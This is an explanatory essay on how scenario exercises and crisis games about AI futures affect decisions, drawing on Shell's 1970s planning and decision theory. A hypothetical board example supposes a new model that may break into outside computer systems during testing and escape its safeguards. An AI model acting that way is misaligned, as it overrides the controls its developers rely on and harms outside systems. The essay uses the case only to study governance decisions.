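# How scenario exercises about AI futures affect decisions at AI developers and governments

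## What scenario exercises are and what counts as an effect on a decision

In a scenario exercise, decision-makers or their advisers work through one or more possible futures. They may read an account of a future, test a plan against several, or act out their own part in one. The practice took its modern form in American defence research in the 1950s, spread to companies and civilian government, and now includes exercises about artificial intelligence (AI). Organisers usually hope that participants will make better decisions afterwards. Testing whether they do requires clear definitions, because "scenario" covers several different activities and "effect" can mean anything from satisfying an audience to averting a disaster.

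### Forecasts, scenarios and exercises

To illustrate all the terms with one example, suppose that a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has a model that can automate much of AI research. The model proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and interprets the results. The company could use it to build a better model, and progress that used to take years might take months.

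A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. An invented example is "There is a 40 per cent chance that AI systems will do more than half of the research at some developer by the end of 2028." Anyone with the right data could check this forecast at the end of 2028, and a forecaster who makes many such statements builds up a track record. Forecasts are less helpful to someone choosing what to do. A minister who hears this one still does not know whether a new reporting rule would help. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a bare probability does not show how an action would change it. Their report comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction.

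A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, which planners do not present as the single expected outcome. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's classic definition, from the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* in the 1960s, is a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. In a scenario about AI, for example, a developer's model takes over most experiments in March and the company tells nobody. In May an employee talks to a newspaper, and in June a rival drops some of its safety tests to catch up. Such a story is useful largely because of its branching points, such as whether the company would have told the government in March if a rule had required it. Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios to be plausible but warned against considering only the most probable ones, since real events have often looked implausible beforehand. A scenario that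 never comes true has therefore not necessarily failed, and the main test of its worth is the difference it makes to the people who use it, not its accuracy.

Scenario planning means building several scenarios and testing an organisation's strategy or choices against each. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios that a government could use in this way. They vary along two uncertainties: whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control advanced AI. A government might test a plan to inspect developers once a year against each scenario. Annual inspection may be enough if progress levels off, but inspectors would arrive too late if automated research compresses years of advances into months. A power to call for an inspection at any time might do acceptably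 well in both cases, which would make it a robust option, meaning one that holds up in all or most of the scenarios considered.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads participants, who take roles and discuss how they would respond to an unfolding fictional event. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the situation stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from more advanced ones, in which the facilitator introduces new messages that change the situation. For example, an AI developer's executives might learn that their model has done most of the company's research for a month, and twenty minutes later that the safety team can no longer review the results in time. They might then discuss who in the room has the authority to stop the work.

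In a crisis game, players must choose actions during the crisis as well as discuss them. One team might play the developer, another the US government and a third the Chinese government, while the organisers work out how each team's moves affect the others. The line between tabletops and crisis games is blurred in practice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's exercises on AI crises as tabletops and mentions that they are also called games. The term "crisis game" fits them because players must settle on advice to the President while the crisis is under way. *Infinite Potential* is an after-action report, which is the organisers' written account of what happened in an exercise and what they conclude from it.

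### From RAND to companies and to AI

Kahn and his colleagues at RAND began using scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Kahn used alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different endings. In the mid-1950s, RAND's social scientists devised a political game in which players made foreign policy under the threat of nuclear war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how universities and the State Department adopted the game as a model. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), the RAND researchers Goldhamer and Speier listed what they thought such games were good for: education, testing a strategy before using it, and finding questions for further research. A proposal for an AI game today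 could list the same uses.

Kahn later directed the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and took the method to business. In December 1969 the institute started a study of the future of the corporation. Nearly 100 multinational companies sponsored it, including Coca-Cola, General Electric and IBM. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the method's appeal to planners' disappointment with numerical forecasts, which extended recent trends and could not account for political and social upheaval. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023), in *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, explain that the oil company Shell built its long-term planning on Kahn's method. Shell became the method's best-known corporate user.

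The move to AI is recent. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and Fox, with a co-author at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, presented a role-play game meant partly to train AI developers and policy professionals for social and ethical problems to come. A related game, *Intelligence Rising*, had reached 43 sessions by 2024. RAND adapted its own older "Day After" crisis format to AI, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, though definitions vary.)

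### Five levels of effect

A claim that an exercise "worked" can mean any of five things: participants enjoyed or valued it (reaction); their beliefs changed (belief); a plan or other document changed (document); a decision, budget or rule changed (decision); or events turned out better than they otherwise would have (outcome).

Participants' reactions to an exercise are easy to establish. If an official plays through the crisis over automated AI research and writes on the feedback form that it was the most useful afternoon of the year, the form is enough evidence of that reaction. Much of what organisers publish about AI exercises is similar evidence. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew their lessons about *Intelligence Rising* from its facilitators' experience, and point to places where they believe the game exposed participants to the complexities of governing AI. This testimony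 is informed, but it comes from people who ran the game. Smith and colleagues record what players said the government would need, such as a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Such remarks are useful for planning, but players may have held these views before the exercise. Counts of activity are even weaker evidence of an effect. Girven reported 52 runs of RAND's AI exercises and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, which measures how much people played but not what resulted.

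An exercise might change an official's belief about how long the government would have to respond once AI did most of a developer's research, from months to weeks. To show that the exercise caused the change, a researcher has to ask the official the same question before and after, and preferably also ask similar officials who did not play. Asking again some months later would show whether the change lasted. Older evidence seldom meets this standard. W. P. Davison, looking back on RAND's political game, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious as players and judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. His recollection is credible and specific, but the change was not measured. Millett's remark about Kahn and the Air Force is likewise a claim about belief, made some sixty years after the event.

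The examples for the three remaining levels are hypothetical. After an exercise, a developer might add a clause to its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The clause could require a security review once AI systems do more than half of the company's research. (Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners revise their assumptions about slower progress at the same threshold.) Two dated versions of the framework would prove that the document changed, but not that anyone at the company will carry out the review.

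A decision has changed when, for example, a company delays internal use of its new model for six weeks while it hires people to monitor it, or a government pays for a team of engineers to inspect automated research. The evidence for such a change is an order, a budget line or a legal text. Uptake is any change in an institution's plans, budgets, rules or actions that can be traced to an exercise, and it includes changes in both documents and decisions.

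Outcome is by far the hardest level to assess. If the new inspectors find a dangerous flaw in a model that other AI systems designed, nobody can observe whether the old arrangements would have missed it. When disasters are rare, even an excellent decision may show no visible benefit for decades. A changed decision may also be a worse one. For example, a vivid scenario in which a rival races ahead could persuade a developer to cut its own tests short.

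Evidence of an effect at one level does not show an effect at the next. Participants can enjoy an exercise and learn nothing, or learn a great deal and lack the authority to act on it. An exercise can also have an effect at a later level without having one at every earlier level. It might change a budget without changing any beliefs, because it gave an official who already wanted the inspection team an occasion to ask for it. People who leave a session irritated after watching their plan fail may still rewrite the plan.

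### Why a decision after an exercise may have another cause

Organisations that commission an exercise on automated AI research are mostly worried about it already, and that worry might have led to the same decision without the exercise. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which is official American doctrine, has senior leaders set priorities based on known risks and earlier findings, and those priorities then guide the objectives of each exercise. This is sensible, but if an agency ranks a danger highly in January, runs an exercise on it in June and buys equipment in September, its existing concern is an obvious reason for both the exercise and the purchase. The doctrine also has agencies write an improvement plan after each exercise and track every corrective action until someone completes it. These records are valuable evidence of uptake, though staff may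 have wanted some of the actions for years.

Real events can also make an exercise's effect harder to isolate. Suppose a government holds a crisis game in March about a developer that hides its automated research. In April a real company admits to something similar, and in May the government announces a disclosure rule. Newspapers, frightened legislators and rival companies were also pushing for such a rule, so the game may not have been the turning point, even if officials sincerely remember it that way and the organisers have an incentive to agree. The game could still have mattered, for example by giving officials a draft rule to use when the news broke, and a historian could look for that draft.

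Well-known success stories do not rule out other explanations for a decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario of a deregulated, globalised market with convincing managers at the delivery company UPS to make an acquisition in 2001 that brought it more than 3,500 retail stores. The scenario may have had that effect, but judging this would require knowing whether UPS was already considering the purchase, what reasons its managers gave at the time, and whether competitors without scenarios were making similar moves. The same article says that empirical evidence of scenario planning's effects on executives' judgment is "almost nonexistent".

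Evaluators can also miss real effects. An exercise may stop a bad proposal before anyone writes it down, or confirm a sound plan that then stays unchanged, and neither effect leaves a trace. Evaluators therefore often separate attribution from contribution, and the Association of Professional Futurists lists the balance between the two among the open questions in judging such work. Attribution means claiming that the decision would not have happened without the exercise, while contribution means claiming that the exercise was one of several causes and describing its part. The weaker claim of contribution still needs support from a draft that predates the exercise and can be compared with the final text, a document that cites the exercise, or a witness who did not help organise it.

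### Which studies can reach which level

| Kind of study | Levels it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback forms and after-action reports | Reaction | Whether players arrived with the same views |
| Survey before and after, with a comparison group | Belief | Whether anyone acts on the new belief |
| Experiment that assigns people at random | Belief, and choices in a set task | Whether the result holds inside a real organisation |
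| Case history from dated documents and interviews | Document and decision | How much other causes contributed |
| Statistical comparison of many organisations | Decision and outcome, as a correlation | Whether better-run organisations plan more |
| Trial that assigns whole organisations at random | All five, in principle | Whether enough comparable organisations would take part |

Experiments isolate a cause by holding other conditions constant, but *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2022) acknowledges that such control may be a poor fit for the complex settings where people actually plan. Case histories examine planning in those settings, but without experimental control. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning*, a book chapter from the Asia School of Business, compares evaluating scenario planning to evaluating medical treatments, where researchers combine several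 kinds of study with different aims and types of data.

For a long time, few researchers attempted the harder levels. RAND researchers reviewed 52 studies for the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) and found little compelling evidence for the large claims people often make about scenarios. Only one study concretely assessed organisational performance. It found that scenario use correlated with higher profits and returns on capital in two British industries, but this could also be because prosperous firms have more time and money for planning.

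Researchers have even fewer ways to study the effects of scenario exercises in AI than in other fields. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few for a useful statistical comparison, and none is likely to let a researcher randomly decide whether it can run exercises to prepare for a crisis. Evidence about their decisions will have to come mostly from case histories, which depend on drafts, budgets and minutes that companies and governments tend to keep private.

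## Theories of how scenarios change decisions and what stops them

A case history can show that a company changed its plan after an exercise, but explaining the change takes a theory of how scenarios affect decision-makers. The best-known theory comes from Pierre Wack, an economist who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981. He thought managers fail to respond to change mainly because they do not see it. A psychological model from the 1970s suggests that they sometimes see it but avoid thinking about it, because the choice it forces on them is too stressful. A political explanation is that managers see the danger but would lose too much by acting on it.

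### Changing a manager's picture of the world

Every manager has a mental model, a working picture of how the relevant part of the world behaves, built from experience and knowledge. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that managers look for possible actions only within this model. An executive at an AI developer who has only seen human researchers make progress might plan three years of hiring without considering that the company's own AI systems could soon do much of the work. Companies have mental models too. Wack noticed that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor saw the steel market differently, and that each acted rationally given its view.

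Wack thought that a scenario changes people's behaviour only if it changes their mental models. He compared scenarios that fail to do this to water on a stone. He came to this view after an early set of Shell scenarios interested managers but changed little of what most of them did.

Planners therefore have to discredit the old picture and help managers build a new one. Wack held that managers must build it themselves from whatever in the scenarios they think is relevant to their own business. This requires planners to know what worries those managers most, and he blamed some later failures on scenarios that had missed their deepest concerns. He also advised including a "surprise-free" scenario, which describes the future that managers already expect. It rarely comes true, but managers who recognise none of the futures tend to feel threatened and reject the exercise. *A perceptive and persistent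 pioneer*, an article about Wack, gives his ideal number as three: the surprise-free scenario and two different worlds. If a set has only an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, managers are tempted to settle on a midpoint between them.

Several studies reviewed in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) provide some independent evidence that mental models lag behind events. Managers at Scottish knitwear firms named almost only other Scottish firms as serious competitors, although Scottish firms account for less than 5 per cent of world production. British estate agents' view of their competition changed little through a significant downturn. Another study compared 25 years of letters to shareholders from two railway companies. The company that survived had adapted its strategy as conditions changed, while the other made no fundamental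 change until it was close to bankruptcy. Two companies are a very small sample, though, and letters to shareholders may not reveal what managers believe.

None of these studies tested whether scenarios can correct an outdated model. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, noted that little empirical research had followed up Wack's work, although researchers often cite his articles. Wack wrote that managers' behaviour will not change unless the company's picture of the world does. That seems too strong, because an exercise can also help an official get money for something he already wanted.

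### Why a list of uncertainties gives a manager nothing to act on

Wack complained that most scenarios merely put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as an oil price of either $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. A manager learns very little from this, since she already knew the price might be high or low. A high price favours developing new fields and a low price favours waiting, but the scenarios do not help her choose whether to develop or wait.

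Wack thought managers could cope with uncertainty, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling without knowing what they would find. In drilling, they could use geological theory, compare similar rock structures and spread the risk in familiar ways. The scenarios presented uncertainty without any comparable basis for judgment.

Wack's remedy was to separate uncertainties from predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain and the river can predict this. Wack thought that there are always some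 predetermined elements but seldom enough for a single forecast, so planners have to work out both what is fixed and what remains open.

Planners can see some of these elements only when they put several facts together. Suppose that three AI developers each plan to triple their computing power by the same quarter, but chip factories can supply only enough chips for two of them. Each plan looks achievable by itself, but at least one must be delayed. It remains uncertain which company will fall behind, and whether it will cut its safety tests to catch up. An executive who sees this can secure her company's chip supply now, and decide in advance which tests to keep if the company does fall behind.

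Wack still used scenarios built from obvious uncertainties, which he called "first-generation" scenarios, to learn how the oil system worked before writing better ones. By his standard, the two uncertainties behind the Centre for Future Generations' AI scenarios would be a starting point. Good writing does not make up for a lack of structure. Wack's second *Scenarios* article (1985) begins with a futurist who had presented six scenarios to him. Wack found them beautifully written but, when pressed, called them "impenetrable".

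The weak point in this method is deciding what is predetermined. Rain in the mountains will reach the plains whatever anyone wants, but some of Wack's predetermined elements depended on his judgment of what oil-producing governments would see as their interest, which is far less certain. An AI developer's next move is more like a government's decision than like the flow of rainwater. If planners wrongly treat something as predetermined, the mistake will appear in every scenario, and the whole set can fail in the same way as a single forecast. Wack thought errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning, which suggests that planners should check their supposed facts before they refine the scenarios.

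### Janis and Mann's four questions

Strategic inertia means keeping to a strategy after the conditions that justified it have changed. Perini (2024) describes it as a top management team's failure to take purposeful action and attributes it to a combination of causes. It can build up unnoticed because commitment to a strategy tends to grow while results are satisfactory. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that some inertia is useful in calm conditions, because it saves managers from making costly and badly considered changes to a strategy that works.

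Wack attributed the problem to what managers fail to see. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann offered a different explanation. Their conflict theory of decision making describes how people cope when every choice could bring serious losses. Wright and colleagues apply the theory to company strategy as a sequence of four questions.

The first question in the sequence is whether the company faces serious risks if it keeps its current strategy. A management team that thinks it doesn't will carry on with little stress and look for hardly any information. Janis and Mann call this response unconflicted adherence, and Wright and colleagues liken it to strategic inertia.

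If the answer is yes or even maybe, the team has to consider whether changing carries serious risks. If it doesn't, the team can replace the threatened strategy with a safe one, again under little stress, which is called unconflicted change.

When both staying on the current course and changing it look dangerous, a team's response depends on whether it thinks it can realistically hope to find a better solution. A team without that hope falls into defensive avoidance, which lowers its initially high stress but doesn't solve the problem. Defensive avoidance can take the form of procrastination (postponing the decision), buck-passing (shifting responsibility for it to someone else) or bolstering (exaggerating the good consequences of the current course and minimising the bad ones).

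A team that does hope for a better solution then judges whether it has enough time to search and deliberate. If it decides there is too little time, it responds with hypervigilance, a state of severe stress close to panic. If it decides there is enough, its stress is moderate and it responds with vigilance, the only one of the five responses in which people search carefully for information and use it.

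A typical scenario exercise changes how people answer the first question, by persuading those who felt safe that their strategy is in danger. The model implies that this can backfire. If participants find no acceptable alternative, they become more stressed and cope by avoiding the subject or talking up the existing strategy, and they may end up more attached to it than before. Wright and colleagues think this happened at a corporation they call Beta Co, where none of the alternatives that managers devised held up across the scenarios. If participants think a better alternative exists but that they have no time to look for it, the same scenario can cause panic.

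The model also implies that the best time for an exercise is after managers have recognised a serious threat and before they have started to avoid it. Wright and colleagues admit that nobody knows how long this interval lasts, or whether it exists at all. Organisers cannot find out by asking managers whether they have begun to avoid the problem, because avoidance is automatic and unconscious according to the theory.

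Answering "maybe" to the third question is enough to keep a team searching, so an exercise only has to make a better solution seem possible, not supply a finished one. Chermack and Coons drew a similar lesson from Wack's work. According to a summary by Futurescreening (2015), they advise that scenarios must at least connect to strategy and options, and that a two-day workshop cannot replace deep thinking.

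The evidence for applying the model to companies is still thin. The model began as a laboratory-based theory of individual decisions. Wright and colleagues compared two companies, and they describe their work as building a theory rather than testing one. They sorted interview quotations into categories based on the model, which they accept is subjective. None of the quotations concerned whether there was enough time, so the comparison provides no evidence about the difference between hypervigilance and vigilance. They also describe the successful company's response as both vigilance and unconflicted change, although these are separate branches of the model.

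### A board considers its next training run

Suppose an AI developer's board must decide whether to approve the company's next training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The run is due to start in eight weeks. The safety team warns that the new model may be able to break into outside computer systems during testing, and that the existing safeguards might not contain it. A rival is about two months behind. The current strategy is to start on time with those safeguards.

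If the directors answer yes to all four questions, they think that starting on time is dangerous and that waiting is also dangerous, because the rival would take the lead. They also think there may be a better option, such as training in stages with a test after each, and that eight weeks is long enough to find out. The model predicts vigilance, which means that the directors ask engineers what the stages would cost, hear from someone who opposes them, and find out whether the rival would accept a joint delay. They may still decide to start on time, since vigilance describes only how people decide.

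If only the first answer changes, the directors hear the same warning from the safety team but believe the present safeguards are good enough. The predicted response is unconflicted adherence, in which the board approves the run in ten minutes and never gets to the other questions. This is the board Wack's method suits best, because the board's main problem is a false picture of the risk.

If only the second answer changes, the directors see the danger of the run but no serious danger in waiting, perhaps because the rival has just announced a long delay. They will probably postpone the run with little argument, which is called unconflicted change. The decision may be right, but because it is easy, the board may not ask what the company will do with the extra time or whether the rival's announcement is true.

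If the third answer changes to no, the directors believe their only options are to start on time or lose. The model then predicts defensive avoidance, which can take three forms, and in each the run starts on schedule. The directors might procrastinate by moving the item to a meeting after the run has begun. They might pass the buck by saying that only a government can settle such questions. Or they might bolster the plan by telling each other that theirs is the most careful company in the industry, so the world is safer if it stays ahead.

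The claim that the world is safer with this company in front could also be correct, so an observer cannot identify bolstering from the words alone. The observer would need to know whether the directors examined the claim, for example by comparing their safeguards with the rival's, or merely found it comforting.

If only the fourth answer changes, the directors have hope of finding a better option but no time to look for it, perhaps because they hear the warning on a Friday and the run starts on Monday. The model predicts hypervigilance. They might cancel the whole project, or approve it with a safeguard that an engineer sketched over the weekend. The model doesn't predict which they would do, only that they are unlikely to weigh the options properly.

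These predictions matter for the design of an exercise. Suppose a calm board works through two scenarios. In the first, the run ends in disaster. In the second, the company waits, the rival goes first and the same disaster follows. The directors now answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. If the model is right, they will be alarmed that afternoon and much less alarmed a month later, and the run will start on time. A better exercise would also test the staged run against both scenarios. If the staged run did acceptably well whether or not the rival waited, the directors would have a robust option to develop, provided they held the exercise early enough to use that option.

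### Politics and incentives

The same board might approve the run mainly because of financial incentives and earlier commitments, rather than perception or stress. The chief executive may have promised investors a new model by spring. The head of product may earn a bonus when it launches, and the company may owe millions for computing time whether or not it uses the time. The board and executives could all privately agree with the safety team and still push for the run to start on time.

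Management researchers have long offered explanations of this kind. Wright and colleagues summarise Richard Rumelt's list of causes of inertia, which includes the direct costs of change, new products that take sales from old ones, vested interests, deadlock between factions, and psychological causes such as pride in past success. In a passage that the Managing Research Library reproduces, Clark Gilbert attributes established firms' reluctance to invest in discontinuous technology either to a wish to preserve market power or to "blinders created by resource dependence". The first is an incentive, while the second is a problem of perception that comes from the firm's dependence on others for its resources.

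Politics can also determine which picture of the world a company acts on. Kaplan (2008), in *Framing Contests*, observed daily strategy making inside one firm. Managers had different "frames", or ways of interpreting ambiguous information, and when these clashed they fought politically over which should prevail. Knowledge at Wharton describes a dispute at the firm, which Kaplan calls CommCorp. Its research laboratory wanted to invest heavily in fibre optics, but others strongly disagreed because they thought the market had dried up. Kaplan told the Rotman School of Management that such disputes end when someone adjusts their frame to neutralise the opposition or win it over.

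This suggests that scenarios can also change decisions by helping one side win an argument, which Wack's theory leaves out. The safety team at the imaginary developer may have wanted a staged run for a year before the exercise. The exercise gives the team a story that every director knows and a chance to propose the idea, and it may win over the finance director. The company then changes course because the team has gained influence relative to the head of product, even though nobody on the team has learned anything new and the head of product may be as opposed as ever.

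Gilbert argued that seeing a change as a threat helps a company change where it invests but makes it harder to change how it uses its resources, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. In *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, Gilbert (2006) found that a newspaper organisation could see digital publishing as both a threat and an opportunity when it set up separate units. If the same pattern holds for AI developers, a frightened board might double the safety budget but spend it all on more of the tests the developer already runs, and an evaluator who looked only at the budget would count this as a success.

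### How to tell the explanations apart

A refusal to change looks much the same to outsiders whatever its cause, so the table lists observations that would help distinguish between the explanations in the board's case.

| Observation | If perception or avoidance blocks change | If politics and incentives block change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews with each director before the exercise | Directors rate the risk as low, or see no workable alternative | Directors rate the risk as high and can name an alternative that would cost them something |
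| The same interviews months later, with no new facts | Concern rose after the exercise and has since faded | Private concern is still high |
| Who opposes a delay | People with similar experience, whatever they stand to lose | People whose budgets, bonuses or shares depend on the launch |
| Bonuses stop depending on the launch date | Little changes | Opposition weakens |
| A workable alternative appears | Directors start to examine it | Those who would lose by it look for ways to block it |

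Some seemingly obvious tests would not distinguish between the two explanations. If the rival agreed to wait and the board then delayed its own run, supporters of the political explanation could say that the incentive to race had gone. Supporters of Janis and Mann could say that the answer to the second question had changed, so the board made an unconflicted change. Changing personal bonuses is a better test because it does not affect the danger to the company.

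Buck-passing is another ambiguous sign, because a manager who says the decision belongs to someone else may be avoiding it or telling the truth. Wright and colleagues note that in one company they studied, the parent group may really have held the power to decide. Checking who has formal authority would settle some of these cases.

Even confidential interviews have limits, because incentives can influence what people sincerely believe. A product chief with a large bonus at stake may honestly conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Both explanations can also be true of the same company. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, mainly blamed defensive avoidance for the failure at Beta Co, but thought that psychological processes set off by the chief executive had made it worse. O'Keefe and Wright (2010), in *Non-receptive organizational contexts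 and scenario planning interventions*, describe another chief executive who resisted strong pressure for change. Either explanation could account for that case.

Published cases are a poor basis for choosing between the theories, because most of them are success stories. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises such accounts for showing neither the limits of scenario planning nor how it works, and calls for careful study of failures. The most useful failures to study would be those where someone interviewed the managers before the exercise.

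## Shell's scenarios and what the company did with them

Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil crisis is the best-known success story in scenario planning. Wack's account is more informative than the popular story that grew out of it, because he reports that managers could do nothing with the first set of scenarios and mostly failed to act on the second. But he ran the unit he was describing, and later writers disagree with him about how much Shell foresaw and whether it acted differently as a result.

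### A planning system for a predictable world

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a planning system that covered the whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the next five in outline. Wack thought managers had unconsciously designed it for a world that would go on much as before. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) add in *Living in the Futures* that top executives soon realised many of their commitments ran well past six years. Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers was a senior executive at the company.

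Also in 1965, a planning manager named Jimmy Davidson asked a company veteran, Ted Newland, to start long-term studies. Newland remembered having little idea of what anyone wanted from him. One early study, of the business environment in the year 2000, concluded that the industry could not keep expanding, that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers, and that the big oil companies might be as slow to adapt as dinosaurs. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead, and their work confirmed this. They found that there would soon be almost no spare capacity to pump crude oil, that consumers would depend on the Gulf states for any extra supply, and that those states would not let production rise as far as consumers wanted.

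Shell's planners therefore knew about the danger before they wrote their first group-wide scenarios. From then on, their main problem was persuading managers to act on it.

Sir David Barran, who chaired one of Shell's two parent companies until 1972, was among the senior people already asking what would happen to oil prices when the Tehran Agreement between the oil companies and the Gulf producers expired in the mid-1970s. In January 1971 the planners produced a probabilistic forecast that did not allow for a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls telling Barran privately that he expected $10 to $12. Jefferson is also an insider, but he arrived as Shell's chief economist in January 1974, when the embargo was already in force.

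### Scenarios that managers could not use

Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French company. He built four possible futures from two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, which favoured national companies. Planning for each future in the usual detail would have almost quadrupled the work, and the exercise produced only obvious strategies that contradicted each other.

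Shell began a group-wide trial in 1971 and kept the old planning system running beside it. The first set again had four scenarios. One continued existing trends. In another, the producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel. In a third, economic growth halved, and in the last, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack considered the set respectable by ordinary standards, but top managers could not base any decision on it. In *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, Turnbull (2022) reports much the same reaction to a presentation in June 1971. Turnbull, a historian from outside the company, worked from Wack's papers and British government archives.

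The team then studied what each oil-producing government would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so its government would probably stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Saudi Arabia had very large reserves, but at the output the oil companies hoped for, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. The planners sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the income, and found no country with plenty of both, so those that could pump much more oil had little reason to do so. Consuming countries' oil imports had been growing by about two million barrels a day each year, and the planners expected even larger increases by the mid-1970s.

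Turnbull describes an episode missing from Wack's article. Wack and his colleagues retreated to a monastery at Lurs in France, where he and Newland decided to frustrate Shell's senior executives over four or five days until they became receptive to the scenarios. Turnbull compares this to a cult's methods. If he is right, the executives were responding to psychological pressure as well as to an analysis of oil reserves.

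### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios to top management in two families.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply is disrupted around 1975, and private companies deal with the shortage |
| A2 | The same disruption occurs, and governments intervene |
| A3 | The same disruption occurs, nobody solves it, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | About ten years of low growth keep demand down to the available supply |
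| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions to each other, and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Oil supply grows fast enough to meet demand, and nothing much changes |

The planners thought the A family of scenarios was much more likely than the B family, but Shell was investing as if one of the B scenarios were certain. Its managers were exploring for oil, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding their markets. The planners wrote the B family to test the beliefs behind these investments. In B3, which they called the "three-miracles" scenario, they worked out what would have to be true for business as usual to continue.

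One of the miracles B3 required was geological, because enough oil had to be found in every producing region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each region separately. If those chances were independent, the probability of success in just three regions would be under 3 per cent. B3 also needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.

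Another miracle was political, since governments that already had more income than they could spend would have to drain their oil reserves for foreign consumers and put the money in banks, where inflation would erode it. The remaining miracle was luck. B3 left no spare capacity, so there could be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand while the scenario lasted.

This device shifts the burden of proof to managers, who can dismiss a predicted crisis as speculation but find it harder to dismiss a list of what their own plans depend on. Wack believed the presentation won top management's attention mainly because the B family discredited the assumptions many of them had relied on. AI developers could make similar lists for their own plans. A developer that intends to keep its current safeguards for two more years could write down how slowly capabilities would have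 to grow, how reliably existing tests would have to catch dangerous behaviour, and how patient rivals would have to be.

Planners can also abuse the device, because almost any plan will seem to need a miracle if they exaggerate what it requires. At Shell, the 30 per cent estimates came from the company's own exploration staff, which made them harder for managers to reject as the planners' invention.

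### "No more than a third"

Top management decided to use scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies. Wack's team then presented the scenarios to the next tier of managers in unusually long meetings, and he thought he had won over a large share of the audience. Over the following months he found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had learned and preparing for the A family of scenarios.

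Wack does not explain how he counted decision centres or what qualified as acting, so the figure is best read as an informed estimate. It is still valuable because planners seldom compare how well their presentations were received with what the audience did next, and Wack did so even though the result reflected poorly on his work. An evaluator relying on feedback forms from those meetings would have judged them a great success.

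Wack blamed the managers' mental models, as his theory would suggest, but their incentives explain the facts about as well. The economy was booming in 1972 and early 1973, and he was asking managers of growing businesses to hold back on refineries and tankers that they had good commercial reasons to want.

He changed the next round of scenarios. The planners now treated the disruption as certain and made it the surprise-free scenario, leaving open only its date, its size and how people would react. They compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend and has to prepare for the rapids. They replaced the B family with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. It took roughly five years to bring a new oil facility into service and fifteen to pay it off. Managers could use the phantoms to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early,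 which is more useful for deciding whether to approve a refinery than asking whether the planners are right.

The team also told each part of the company what the disruption would mean for its business. It told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and those in refining and marketing that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. For decades, another year or two of growth in refining and marketing had made up for any overinvestment. Because nobody knew when the oil shock would come, the planners simulated one before, during and after an economic downturn.

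Wack presents this round as the one that worked, but other accounts cast doubt on the order of events. According to Jefferson, the term "the Rapids" first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, also date it to 1974. Wilkinson and Kupers list six scenarios issued in January 1973 and two more, about an energy shortage, nine months later, in the month of the embargo. Wack's team may well have presented the new ideas before they appeared in print. But if these dates are right, most managers had very little time to absorb the improved version before the embargo.

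### What the embargo did

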